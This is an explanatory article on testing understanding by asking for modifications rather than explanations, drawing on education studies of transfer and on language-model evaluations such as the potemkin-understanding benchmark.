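# Testing Understanding by Modification Rather Than Explanation in AI Evaluations

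## What it means to test understanding by asking for a change

A modification test asks a person or an AI system to change something, such as a program or a circuit, so that it meets a new requirement or works again after a fault, without breaking the rest. Examiners treat a correct change as evidence of understanding because they reason that someone who understands how a thing works should be able to change it deliberately. An explanation test, which is more familiar, asks the subject to define a thing, describe it or give reasons for how it works. Explanation tests are easy to give, and schools rely on them. But a student can recite a textbook paragraph without understanding it, and a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text) can write such a paragraph on almost any subject.

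*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a case in which a request for a change exposed a gap in programmers' understanding. One group had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. A second group had to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full documentation, the annotated program text and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that made no use of facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The first group spotted the problem instantly. Naur concluded that programmers have a "theory" of their program that no document fully conveys. In his account, someone with this theory can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each of its parts and respond constructively to a demand for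 a change. The story is an anecdote, and the first group judged the second group's proposals.

### Three kinds of test

A prediction test falls between explaining a system and changing it. It asks what the system will do under stated conditions, including after a change. *Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) uses the example of a full adder, a circuit that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives their sum as a two-digit binary number. A prediction test might supply the inputs 1, 1 and 0 and ask for the output (binary 10, or two). It can also give an output and ask which inputs could have produced it. An explanation test might ask why an AND gate, which is on only when both its inputs are on, has just switched on. If the first input was on all along and the second came on a moment ago, a proper explanation is that the second input came on.

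Their scheme goes back to Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016), in *About Understanding*, who hold that an agent understands something to the degree that its internal models capture the thing's parts, and the relations among them, completely and accurately. They propose four tests and rank them:

- Prediction is the crudest, because correlations are often enough for it.
- Goal achievement asks for an effective plan to bring about some state, and so needs knowledge of causes.
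- Explanation ranks higher still, because an agent can sometimes reach a goal through "hacks" and "back doors".
- Re-creation, building the thing or a sufficient model of it, is the strongest.

None of these is quite a modification test. In the adder example, goal achievement means switching two of the inputs at the right moments so that a chosen point in the circuit turns on before a deadline while another stays off. The circuit doesn't change. Re-creation means building, for instance, an OR gate (on when at least one input is on) out of an AND gate and three NOT gates. A modification test combines elements of both. Suppose an adder's OR gate has burned out and a technician has only AND and NOT gates. The technician has a goal, has to re-create one part, and has to know what that part must do for the rest of the circuit to work.

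Thórisson and colleagues put explanation above goal achievement, which is less of a problem for modification tests than it may look. They had in mind a demanding sort of explanation, one that identifies the causes that matter and omits the rest, and they wrote when few machines could explain anything. Bieger and Thórisson call explanation a capability "currently lacking in virtually all AI systems". Fluent explanation is now among the easiest things for a language model to produce, so a good-sounding one counts for less. The point about hacks still holds, and it applies to modification tests as much as to any other way of reaching a goal. Thórisson and colleagues advised using all four tests, since leaving any out risks finding understanding where there is none, or missing it where it exists.

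There is also a decent statistical case for asking for explanations. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding purely by answers to questions. Someone understands a subject if their average score over all its questions clears a pass mark (0.7, say) and ridiculous answers are extremely rare (below one in a thousand, say). An examiner needs about 3,000 random questions without a single ridiculous answer to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that explanations reduce this number because an explanation of one answer implies the ability to answer many similar questions.

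An explanation shows understanding only if the explainer can apply it. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) distinguish what-questions, which ask for facts, from why-questions, which ask for explanations, and what-if questions, which ask how things would differ under other conditions. They expect an agent that can answer what-if questions to be able to answer why-questions too. An agent that answers some why-questions but fails at what-if questions still has some understanding, in their view, but a less sophisticated kind. Their what-if questions range from changing a quantity inside a model, such as the stiffness of a spring, to introducing an event from outside it, such as the spring breaking.

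### "What if things had been different?"

Barman and colleagues take their what-if questions from the philosopher James Woodward. The main example in his *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The textbook formula is E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. For Woodward, the derivation explains the field because it shows how the field would change with more charge or at a greater distance. The same method gives the field of a wire bent into a circle or wound into a coil, and it shows that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

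Woodward is referring to interventions, which are changes to one factor that affect the outcome, if at all, only through that factor. A person or a natural process can bring them about. The focus on interventions separates explaining from forecasting. A falling barometer predicts a storm quite well, but turning its dial doesn't prevent the storm. A person who knows only the correlation would pass a test on predicting tomorrow's weather without knowing what would have to change for the weather to be different.

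In a modification test, the tester describes a desired effect and asks for a change that produces it, whereas in a what-if question the tester describes a change and asks for its effect. A modification test often has many possible answers, some of them bad, which causes much of the difficulty in scoring. But the tester can run the changed system and observe the result instead of judging prose.

Astronomers understand stars even though nobody can intervene on one. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, ties understanding a thing to being able to manipulate it, but requires only mental manipulation. A practical test has to assess that ability through something the subject can alter, such as a model of the star.

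### What a system can do and what it has inside

If a subject passes the test, its success might be the understanding itself or only a sign of it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts views on this into two main families. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, while on model-based accounts it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation that mirrors how the parts of the target depend on each other. There are also hybrid accounts, and some people add requirements about the system's history or subjective experience.

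As an illustration, Chen and colleagues compare two systems that give the distance an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real observations, with one distance for each of a finite set of times. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. On some assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, which affects the observations. Of two scientists invented by Chen and colleagues, Dr Benchmark prefers LOOK-UP because it scores higher, while Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal workings capture something about how falling works.

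An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the examiner asks about a time that is not in the table, which LOOK-UP cannot answer. This ability to generalize is why ability-based testers care so much about unfamiliar cases (education researchers study the human version as transfer). Barman and colleagues defend the ability view partly by arguing that people rarely inspect the mechanism behind a student's exam answers. The model-based view also has a known weakness. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and most of us would hesitate to say this person understands the law.

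### The same two systems on the Moon

Chen and colleagues leave both systems on Earth. Moving them is an illustration added here, to show what a demand for change brings out. On the Moon g is about 1.6, so everything falls more slowly:

| Time (seconds) | Fall on Earth (metres) | Fall on the Moon (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 7.2 |

Converting EQUATION only requires replacing 9.8 with 1.6, and the formula is then right for every time, including times not listed in the table. LOOK-UP needs a new entry in every row. An editor who knows nothing about gravity would have to measure the new distances. An editor who knows that distance is proportional to g can multiply each entry by 1.6/9.8, or about 0.163, but has to supply that knowledge because the table doesn't contain it.

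The multiplication isn't quite accurate either, because LOOK-UP's entries are real observations of falls slowed slightly by air, and scaling them keeps that effect. If the two-second entry were 19.3 metres instead of the ideal 19.6, scaling it would give 3.15 metres, but the distance on the Moon, which has practically no air, would be 3.2. The formula ignores air, which lost it marks on Earth but doesn't matter on the Moon.

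Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) make a related point in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*. Galileo's law of free fall, which they write as h = 4.9t², would fail for an object dropped on Mars. Newton's laws would still hold there because they treat the planet's mass and radius as variables. EQUATION falls between the two. It includes g, so an editor can see what to replace, but someone has to supply the new value, 1.6. With Newton's laws, the editor could calculate that value from the mass and radius.

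Neither system edits itself, so the ease of the change is evidence about the system's structure, while the skill used to make it is evidence about the editor. An easy change may show little about the editor. A person could convert EQUATION by replacing the only 9.8 on the page with the 1.6 given in the question. The formula has already isolated what matters, so editing it is a rather poor test of the editor, and editing the table would be a better one.

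### Programs and neural networks

Most of the systems that testers ask people and machines to change are programs or neural networks. A program is a set of written instructions that a computer carries out, and EQUATION could be a single line in a program. A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a test might give the program 2 and expect 19.6. Because such a test checks only that input, testers often use hidden tests, which the subject could not see while making the change.

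A neural network is also a program, but its written instructions specify hardly any of its behaviour. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome on. The weights stay fixed while the network is in use, while the intermediate values, called activations, change with every input. In EQUATION, the 9.8 is a bit like a weight, and the 4 that results from squaring two seconds is a bit like an activation. The weights come from training, in which a procedure repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Training doesn't label the weights the way "g" labels the 9.8. A modification test on a network may let the subject alter weights or overwrite activations mid-computation, but most of the work is finding the right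 ones.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits that followed Newton's laws, until it predicted trajectories accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then briefly trained it on a new task, outputting the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples. This one predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers fitted a formula to its outputs, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between slices of the data. The experiment closely resembles a modification test, with the experimenters making the change. The network had the same problem as LOOK-UP at a much larger scale, but it could handle new solar systems, so testing it on unfamiliar cases of the same task would not have revealed the problem.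 It is less clear why the network failed to learn the law, a question that *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes up as unresolved.

### What a pass and a failure can show

Passing is good evidence of understanding only if the subject had no shortcut, meaning a way to pass without the understanding the test is meant to detect. Five shortcuts recur in work on modification tests, and all of them could work on the Moon exercise. First, the subject may remember the answer from a table of lunar falls. Second, the checks may be weak. If the tester looks only at the two-second row, a subject who changes only that row will pass. Third, a subject who can see the results can try values of g until 3.2 comes out. Fourth, a tool may do the work, which also raises the question of who counts as the one who understands. Fifth, a powerful optimization procedure can adjust every number in a system until the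 outputs match, without anyone or anything knowing what the numbers mean.

Shortcuts matter even on an ability-based account of understanding, because they usually fail when the task changes, and on a model-based account they matter whether or not they ever fail.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shortcut can weaken the test. Suppose half the people in a group understand free fall, and nine in ten of them pass the Moon test, compared with one in ten of the others. Then 90% of the people who pass understand free fall. If a shortcut raises the pass rate among the others to six in ten, that figure drops to 60%. Passing is then only weak evidence of understanding, since 50% of the whole group understands free fall.

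Even a change that works everywhere may not fully show that whoever made it understands the program. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, "all correct", some of which fit the program's design while others are patches added to it. Software tests check only the program's behaviour, so they can't tell these apart.

Failure needs the same care, because it shows a lack of understanding only if nothing else caused it. Bieger and Thórisson mention a system that has very accurate models but gives wrong answers because it cannot reason backwards from effects to causes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the argument for language models, using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a system has the internal means to do) and performance (what it visibly does). A failed task counts against a capacity only if no equally good explanation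 leaves the capacity in place. Such explanations include extra demands of the task and limits on computation. In the invented group, if a faulty calculator made half of those who understand free fall fail, while nine in ten of the others still failed, more than a third of the people who failed would understand free fall. The obvious remedy is to replace the calculator and run the test again.

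## Transfer tests in education research

Education researchers have used tests similar to the modification test for more than a century. They study transfer, the use in one situation of something learned in another. In *Learning and Transfer*, a review of the research for American educators, the National Research Council (2000) noted that two ways of teaching can produce equal scores when pupils only have to repeat a lesson but very different scores when they have to use it in a new situation.

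### The parallelogram problem

Max Wertheimer, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, observed a class learning to find the area of a parallelogram. The teacher showed the pupils how to cut a triangle off one end and move it to the other. This makes a rectangle with the same base and height, so the area is base times height. The pupils did well and could reproduce the proof, according to Schoenfeld (1988) in *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results*. But they got stuck when Wertheimer gave them a parallelogram in an unusual position and a figure that only resembled a parallelogram but whose area could be found by the same argument.

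The steps fail on the altered figure, but the reason behind them still holds. For example, a parallelogram might have a base of 3, a height of 4, and a top edge that starts 5 units to the right of where the bottom edge starts. A pupil who has learned to drop a perpendicular from the upper left corner to the base will find that it misses the base. A pupil who knows why the steps worked can add a triangle on the right and remove an identical one on the left, which leaves a 3 by 4 rectangle and shows that the parallelogram's area is still 12.

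Even this figure has a shortcut, since a pupil who sees a 3 and a 4 on the page can multiply them. Wertheimer's near-parallelograms are better because no textbook formula covers them. If one side of a figure bulges outwards and the opposite side has a matching dent, moving the bulge into the dent gives a rectangle. In the version that the National Research Council recounts, pupils also had to tell solvable figures from unsolvable ones, where presumably the bulge and the dent don't match. Pupils who had learned by rote answered, "We haven't had that yet." Romashchuk (2023), in *Activity-Based Approach to the Teaching and Psychology of Insightful Problem Solving*, retells another of Wertheimer's cases, in which a girl worked out the area for herself by moving one end of the figure to the other side.

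Wertheimer's son, Michael Wertheimer (1996), uses a toy bridge in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking* to describe what the successful pupils had grasped. The length of the horizontal block depends on the distance between the two uprights, and the uprights must be roughly equal in height. The colour of the blocks doesn't matter. Someone who understands the bridge knows which features depend on each other, and so knows what else must change if the uprights move apart.

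The parallelogram story comes from classroom observation and has no pass rates. *Producing or reproducing reasoning* (2017) gives pass rates for a similar problem from Plato, which is to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. (The answer is to use the given square's diagonal as the side of the new square.) The researchers led participants through the argument question by question, and 97.4% of the questions were answered. Afterwards, only 57% of participants marked the diagonal on a new square. Nobody in a control group did, so the lesson worked, but a large minority had followed every step and still could not repeat the idea on another square.

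How people learn a rule seems to affect how well they can apply it to new problems. *Grounding mathematics in an integrated conceptual structure, part I* (2025) tested this with trigonometry problems, some covered in the lesson and others held back. A lesson that grounded the rules in a geometrical picture improved performance on the held-back problems more than no lesson did. Formal rules alone did not produce this transfer.

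Ordinary school tests miss the difference because they mostly leave the figure unchanged. Schoenfeld describes pupils who, when asked for (274 + 274 + 274)/3, added and then divided. They got the right answer without noticing that they didn't need to calculate. In an American national assessment, 13-year-olds had to say how many buses an army needs for 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. Seventy percent did the long division correctly, but only 23% of the pupils gave the right answer, 32. Another 29% wrote that the army needs "31 remainder 12" buses.

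Schoenfeld also ran interviews in which college students proved a theorem about a circle and then had to construct that same circle with straightedge and compass. The proof supplied the answer, but nearly a third of the students began the construction with guesses that contradicted what they had just proved. These students seem to have had the relevant knowledge, since they had written it down minutes earlier.

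### Having the knowledge and not using it

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, designed experiments that separate having a piece of knowledge from using it. They gave students the radiation problem, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The students had to find a way to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys it.

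Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force cannot. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In a second version, the groups take the roads to stage an impressive parade, so the solution looks the same but the problem is different. The table shows how many students then proposed the converging rays.

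| Experiment and condition | Students | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| II: no story | 50 | 8% |
| II: parade story, with a hint to use it | 45 | 49% |
| II: attack story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| IV: attack story memorized among others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| IV: the same, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| V: attack story memorized alone, before any hint | 17 | 41% |
| V: the same students, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

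Experiment IV is the most informative, although its groups are very small. All 27 students memorized three stories, supposedly for a recall test, and only the attack story was relevant. Students given the hint were told only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how to apply it. Both groups remembered the attack story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Three students succeeded without the hint, but two of them gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student in fifteen noticed the connection.

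Larger samples gave less extreme figures. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarize the usual pattern in these studies as about 10% success with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Transfer also depends on how similar the two problems look. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that beginners in statistics and programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next, but make such connections much less often when the problems come from different fields and look different.

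Solving the first problem oneself does not guarantee transfer either. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem before the doctor's, and 22 of them thought of dividing the army. Only 9 of those 22 (41%) then proposed converging rays, although the instructions said the first problem might contain hints. Of the other 23 students, 3 did (13%).

A student who fails the radiation problem may therefore know everything needed to solve it but not realize that the story is relevant. A tester can check for this by giving the problem first without a hint and then with one. Someone who fails both times probably lacks the knowledge, while someone who passes only with the hint has it but didn't think to use it. For many purposes, needing the hint is still a problem. The programmers who extended Naur's compiler had a similar problem with its documentation,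 and in most maintenance work nobody is there to point out which part is relevant.

People can also apply old knowledge too readily. The National Research Council describes experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. One group practised on problems that all had the same roundabout solution. They then had to obtain 20 units with jars holding 23, 49 and 3, which can be done by taking 3 from 23. On problems of this kind, 74% of the adults who had practised used the roundabout method (here 49 − 23 − 3 − 3), compared with none of those who hadn't. Both methods give the right amount, so a tester who checks only the result would see no difference between the groups.

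### How far is far?

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how often transfer happens. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (2005) lists scholars who find hardly any evidence of it, others who think it is everywhere if one knows where to look, and others who doubt that the concept is workable. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that much of this dispute comes from comparing "apples and oranges", because people call a task "near" or "far" without saying in which respect. They distinguish nine respects, three about what transfers and six about the situation, and regard any single estimate of the size of far transfer as misguided.

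Suppose a student has written a short program that finds the largest number in a list of positive numbers. The program sets a variable called "best" to 0, then goes through the list, replacing the value of "best" with any number greater than it. For the list 3, 8, 5, the variable goes from 0 to 3, then to 8, and stays at 8. As a modification test, the teacher now asks the student to make the program find the smallest number instead.

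The student must replace "greater than" with "less than" and also change the starting value, for example to the first number in the list. If the student made only the first, more obvious change, the program would return 0 for every list, because no positive number is less than 0. The next table places this exercise on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, assuming that the teacher sets it in the same lesson.

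| Dimension | What can vary | The smallest-number exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure, a way of representing a problem, or a general principle | A procedure for reversing the comparison, a principle for the starting value |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or quality of approach | Accuracy, if the teacher only runs the program |
| Memory demands | Carrying out a given method, recognizing that it applies, or recalling it unaided | The program is in view, but nothing points to the starting value |
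| Knowledge domain | The same subject or another | The same |
| Physical context | The same place or another | The same |
| Time | Minutes to years | Minutes |
| Function | Schoolwork, a job, play | Schoolwork both times |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Alone both times |
| Modality | Written, spoken, hands-on and so on | Typed code both times |

This is near transfer in every aspect of the situation, but it can still expose a student who doesn't know what the starting value is for. The radiation problem is far transfer in subject matter, from warfare to medicine, but near transfer in time and place, because students saw both problems in one session. A modification test can therefore be demanding even when the situation is close to the original one. To test whether the understanding lasts or carries over to new situations, a tester would have to vary other dimensions, for instance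 by giving the student someone else's program a year later.

What a failure means also depends on the altered version's distance from the original. *Inflexible Knowledge*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes a student who has learned about classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal, such as a bell, that regularly precedes food. She recognizes a new example that resembles the one she learned, but not one without dogs, food or bells. She has more than rote knowledge, since she handled a case she had never seen, but what she knows is still tied to the surface of the original example. Testers therefore have reason to use several altered versions at different distances, because a single distant one would not distinguish this student from someone who had only memorized a definition.

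### Readiness to learn

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz raised a different objection in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999). In the usual transfer test, people work alone, in one sitting, without books, feedback or a chance to revise. Bransford and Schwartz called this "sequestered problem solving", after the way courts isolate juries. They thought such tests make people look less capable than they are, because much of the benefit of an education is being better prepared to learn new things. They proposed testing that benefit directly, and called it "preparation for future learning".

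In one example, fifth-grade pupils and college students had to write a plan for saving bald eagles from extinction. Both groups wrote poor plans, so a tester who looked only at the plans would have concluded that the extra years of schooling had contributed nothing. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The children asked mostly about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked how eagles depend on their habitat, which one would need to know to write a better plan.

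Schwartz and Taylor Martin tested the idea experimentally in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning* (2004). They taught ninth-grade students about comparing scores from different scales, such as results in two unlike sports. Half of the students received a method and practised it, while the rest had to invent their own. For half of each group, the test afterwards included a worked example of the standard method, and all the students later met a problem that required that method. About 60% of the students who had tried to invent a method and then saw the worked example solved the problem, compared with roughly a third in each of the other three groups.

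Without the worked example, the two ways of teaching looked equally good, so an ordinary transfer test would have found no difference. Students who had been given a method and practised it gained little or nothing from the example. A test with learning materials can therefore measure more than copying, since everyone in the relevant groups could have copied from the example, but mainly those whose earlier work had prepared them could use it.

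The National Research Council reports a similar experiment on college students. One group summarized a text about human memory and then heard a lecture. Another group compared simplified data from memory experiments and then heard the same lecture. A third spent twice as long on the data but heard no lecture. All three then predicted the results of a new memory study, so this was a prediction test. The group that worked on the data and heard the lecture did much better than the other two.

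*Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) compared two orders of teaching physics. In the first experiment, with 128 adolescents, some students learned the concepts and formulas (density, for example) before working on a set of cases, and others had to invent formulas for the same cases before they were taught any. Both groups did equally well on standard word problems, but the inventing group more often applied the underlying idea, a ratio between two quantities, to topics unrelated to density.

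A modification test given without documentation measures what the subject already knows. If the subject may read the manual, run the program and ask questions, the test also measures how well the subject learns, which is closer to what most jobs require. The same person can get very different results on the two versions, so the tester has to decide in advance which to measure. A tester can measure both by giving the manual to some subjects and not to others, as Schwartz and Martin did with the worked example.

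### What explaining is good for

The perfect proofs from the parallelogram class don't count against explanation in general, because reproducing someone else's explanation is different from working one out. Michelene Chi and colleagues tested the effect of working one out in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994). Fourteen eighth-grade students read a text about blood circulation and, after each line, had to explain to themselves what it meant. Ten others read the text twice without explaining. Scores rose by 32% in the explaining group and 22% in the other. The students who explained most all arrived at a correct picture of how blood moves through the heart, lungs and body, which many of the rest did not. Because these students chose how much to explain, their advantage may partly reflect ability. The comparison between the two groups avoids that problem, but 24 students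 is a small sample.

Hearing an explanation can also help, provided that the learner has something to apply it to. The National Research Council describes a 1908 experiment in which two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target 12 inches under water. One group also heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes an underwater object appear to be somewhere else. Both groups did equally well in practice, but when the experimenters changed the depth to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better. The change in depth tested transfer, as Wertheimer's altered figures did.

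Trying to explain something can also show people that they understand it less well than they thought. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. People rated themselves lower after they had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures, such as recipes, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they know a capital. People can easily mistake familiarity with a device's visible parts for knowledge of its mechanism.

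The participants also had to answer a pointed question about each device, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. This question is hard to answer with a vague description because it requires a plan for making the lock do something it is supposed to prevent. Explaining the devices let participants check their own understanding, and it worked because they were trying to get the mechanism right. An examiner judging someone else's explanation has less evidence, because the finished text doesn't show whether the writer struggled with it.

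### Students explaining their own programs

Programming courses let teachers compare these tests on the same people, because students both change code and talk about it. Such comparisons require checking that the students learned to program at all. Early studies of LOGO, a programming language for children, often found no transfer to general problem solving, but the National Research Council notes that many of them had not measured how much LOGO the children knew. When researchers explicitly taught children how to find and correct errors in programs, and told them that the same steps would apply elsewhere, the share of correct directions the children wrote for other people rose from 33% to 55%.

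For the smallest-number program, a tracing question asks for the value of "best" after each step with the list 3, 8, 5, so it is a prediction test. An explaining question asks what the whole program does. For the original version, a good answer is that it finds the largest number, while a weak one describes the code line by line ("it sets best to 0, then it looks at each number"). A writing question asks for a new program.

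In *Relationships Between Reading, Tracing and Writing Skills in Introductory Programming* (2008), Mike Lopez and colleagues compared how well students traced, explained and wrote code, using exam answers from students who had taken one semester of programming. Tracing and explaining each correlated with writing. Together, scores for explaining and for tracing loops accounted for 46% of the variation in writing scores. Raymond Lister and colleagues found a compatible pattern in 2009. Students who couldn't trace code usually couldn't explain it, and those who wrote code reasonably well could usually both trace and explain it.

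So explanation tests are some evidence of programming skill, at least for beginners who have to produce both the code and the explanation themselves. But more than half of the variation in code writing remains unaccounted for, and some of that will be noise from short exams. The correlation also comes from comparing students with each other, so it doesn't show whether a particular student understands a working program they have handed in.

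Teemu Lehtinen and colleagues studied that question in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021). Students in an online introductory course submitted a program and then answered questions about its structure and what happens when it runs. About a third struggled, even though they had written the programs themselves, before AI coding assistants were in common use. Some may have arrived at working code by trial and error, or by adapting an example without examining its details. Others may simply have lacked the vocabulary, which would make the explanation test too harsh. The later results somewhat favour the first possibility, because answering well-chosen questions correctly was more strongly associated with succeeding in the course, and with staying in it, than submitting a correct program was.

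## Language models that define a concept but fail to edit an example of it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to define concepts such as the haiku, and then to recognize, write and repair examples of them. Nearly all the definitions were correct, but many of the repairs failed. The researchers called this pattern "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

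### Why an exam works on people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept, yet we usually conclude from a good mark that the student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues think this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of the correct 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question is enough to expose the mistake.

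Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that no person who misunderstands the concept would label entirely correctly, meaning that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*.

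Suppose people only ever hold three views of the haiku: that it has 5-7-5 syllables, that it has 5-8-5, or that any three lines will do. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because only people with the correct view reject it. But a model might have a fourth interpretation, in which the second and third lines need 7 and 5 syllables and the first can have any number. It would pass the test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, but it would wrongly accept a 2-7-5 poem.

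Keystone sets are valid tests of models when F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals F_h, the set that people might have. It would also be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone set correctly but does not have the correct interpretation, f*. Its exam scores still predict performance on similar questions, so a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample. But they may not predict how well the model uses the concept elsewhere.

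### Asking for a definition, then for an edit

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands it. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL.

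Besides defining each concept, the models had to use it in three ways. In classification, a model labels an example as an instance of the concept or not. In generation, it writes a new example under extra constraints, such as a haiku about friendship that contains the word "shield". In editing, it changes an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one.

Editing is the closest of these tasks to a modification test. For literary techniques, Mancoridis and colleagues removed words that the technique depended on and asked for replacements. In one example, the first line of a haiku was a blank followed by "man", and the other two lines already had 7 and 5 syllables. GPT-4o had defined the haiku correctly, but it filled the blank with "Old" when the line needed four more syllables, as in "melancholy".

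Another item used the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The poem's lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost". GPT-4o described the scheme correctly but filled the blank with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

The game theory items require more than filling in a missing word. In one, John and Alexa each decide whether to dress up or dress down for a first date. Each gets a payoff of −10 if their choices differ and +5 if both dress down. If both dress up, John gets +2 and Alexa gets −3. The model has to turn this into a symmetric game, in which payoffs depend on the strategies and not on who plays them. Changing Alexa's −3 to +2 is enough. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a web page of benchmark items and model answers, lists a 57% solve rate for this item.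 DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL returned tables that still contained the +2 and −3.

A model could pass this item with a cruder rule, making the two players' payoffs equal in every outcome. Asking it for a game that is not symmetric can reveal whether it is using that rule. Llama 3.3 responded to that request with the payoffs below. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell, and the names A and B are added here.

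| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The edit failed because the game is symmetric: either player gets 2 for playing A and 1 for playing B. It looks lopsided only because two cells contain unequal numbers.

For the biases, models had to write one line of dialogue to add a bias to a real Reddit post or remove one from it. In one item, the bias to add was the sunk cost fallacy, persisting with something only because of what one has already put into it. Qwen2-VL wrote "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is nearly the opposite.

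The scoring did not check whether the edit preserved everything else, which is part of a modification test. In game theory, a program checked only whether the result was a valid instance of the concept. A model could have passed by discarding John and Alexa and supplying a symmetric game from memory.

### How often the models failed

The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). The potemkin rate is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Across all models, it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

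The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. Classification questions have two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right. The researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 stands for chance performance, and a rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. Generation and editing have no such chance level, because random words hardly ever make a haiku, so a rate of 0.40 on these tasks means that 40% of the answers were wrong. The models had their lowest error rate on classification, although it has the highest potemkin rate.

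The next table breaks the errors down by field. It averages the seven models' rates and halves the classification figures to undo the scaling.

| Field | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did worse at recognizing a bias in a stranger's post than at inventing an example of one, but in game theory they did much worse at inventing examples than at recognizing them. The extra constraints on the game theory examples probably explain some of that difficulty. One type of item requires a game whose equilibrium has a player choosing the first action with a given probability, such as 0.3. Another requires a three-by-three table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), sometimes with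 no repeated numbers. A model could understand the concept and still get the algebra or bookkeeping wrong.

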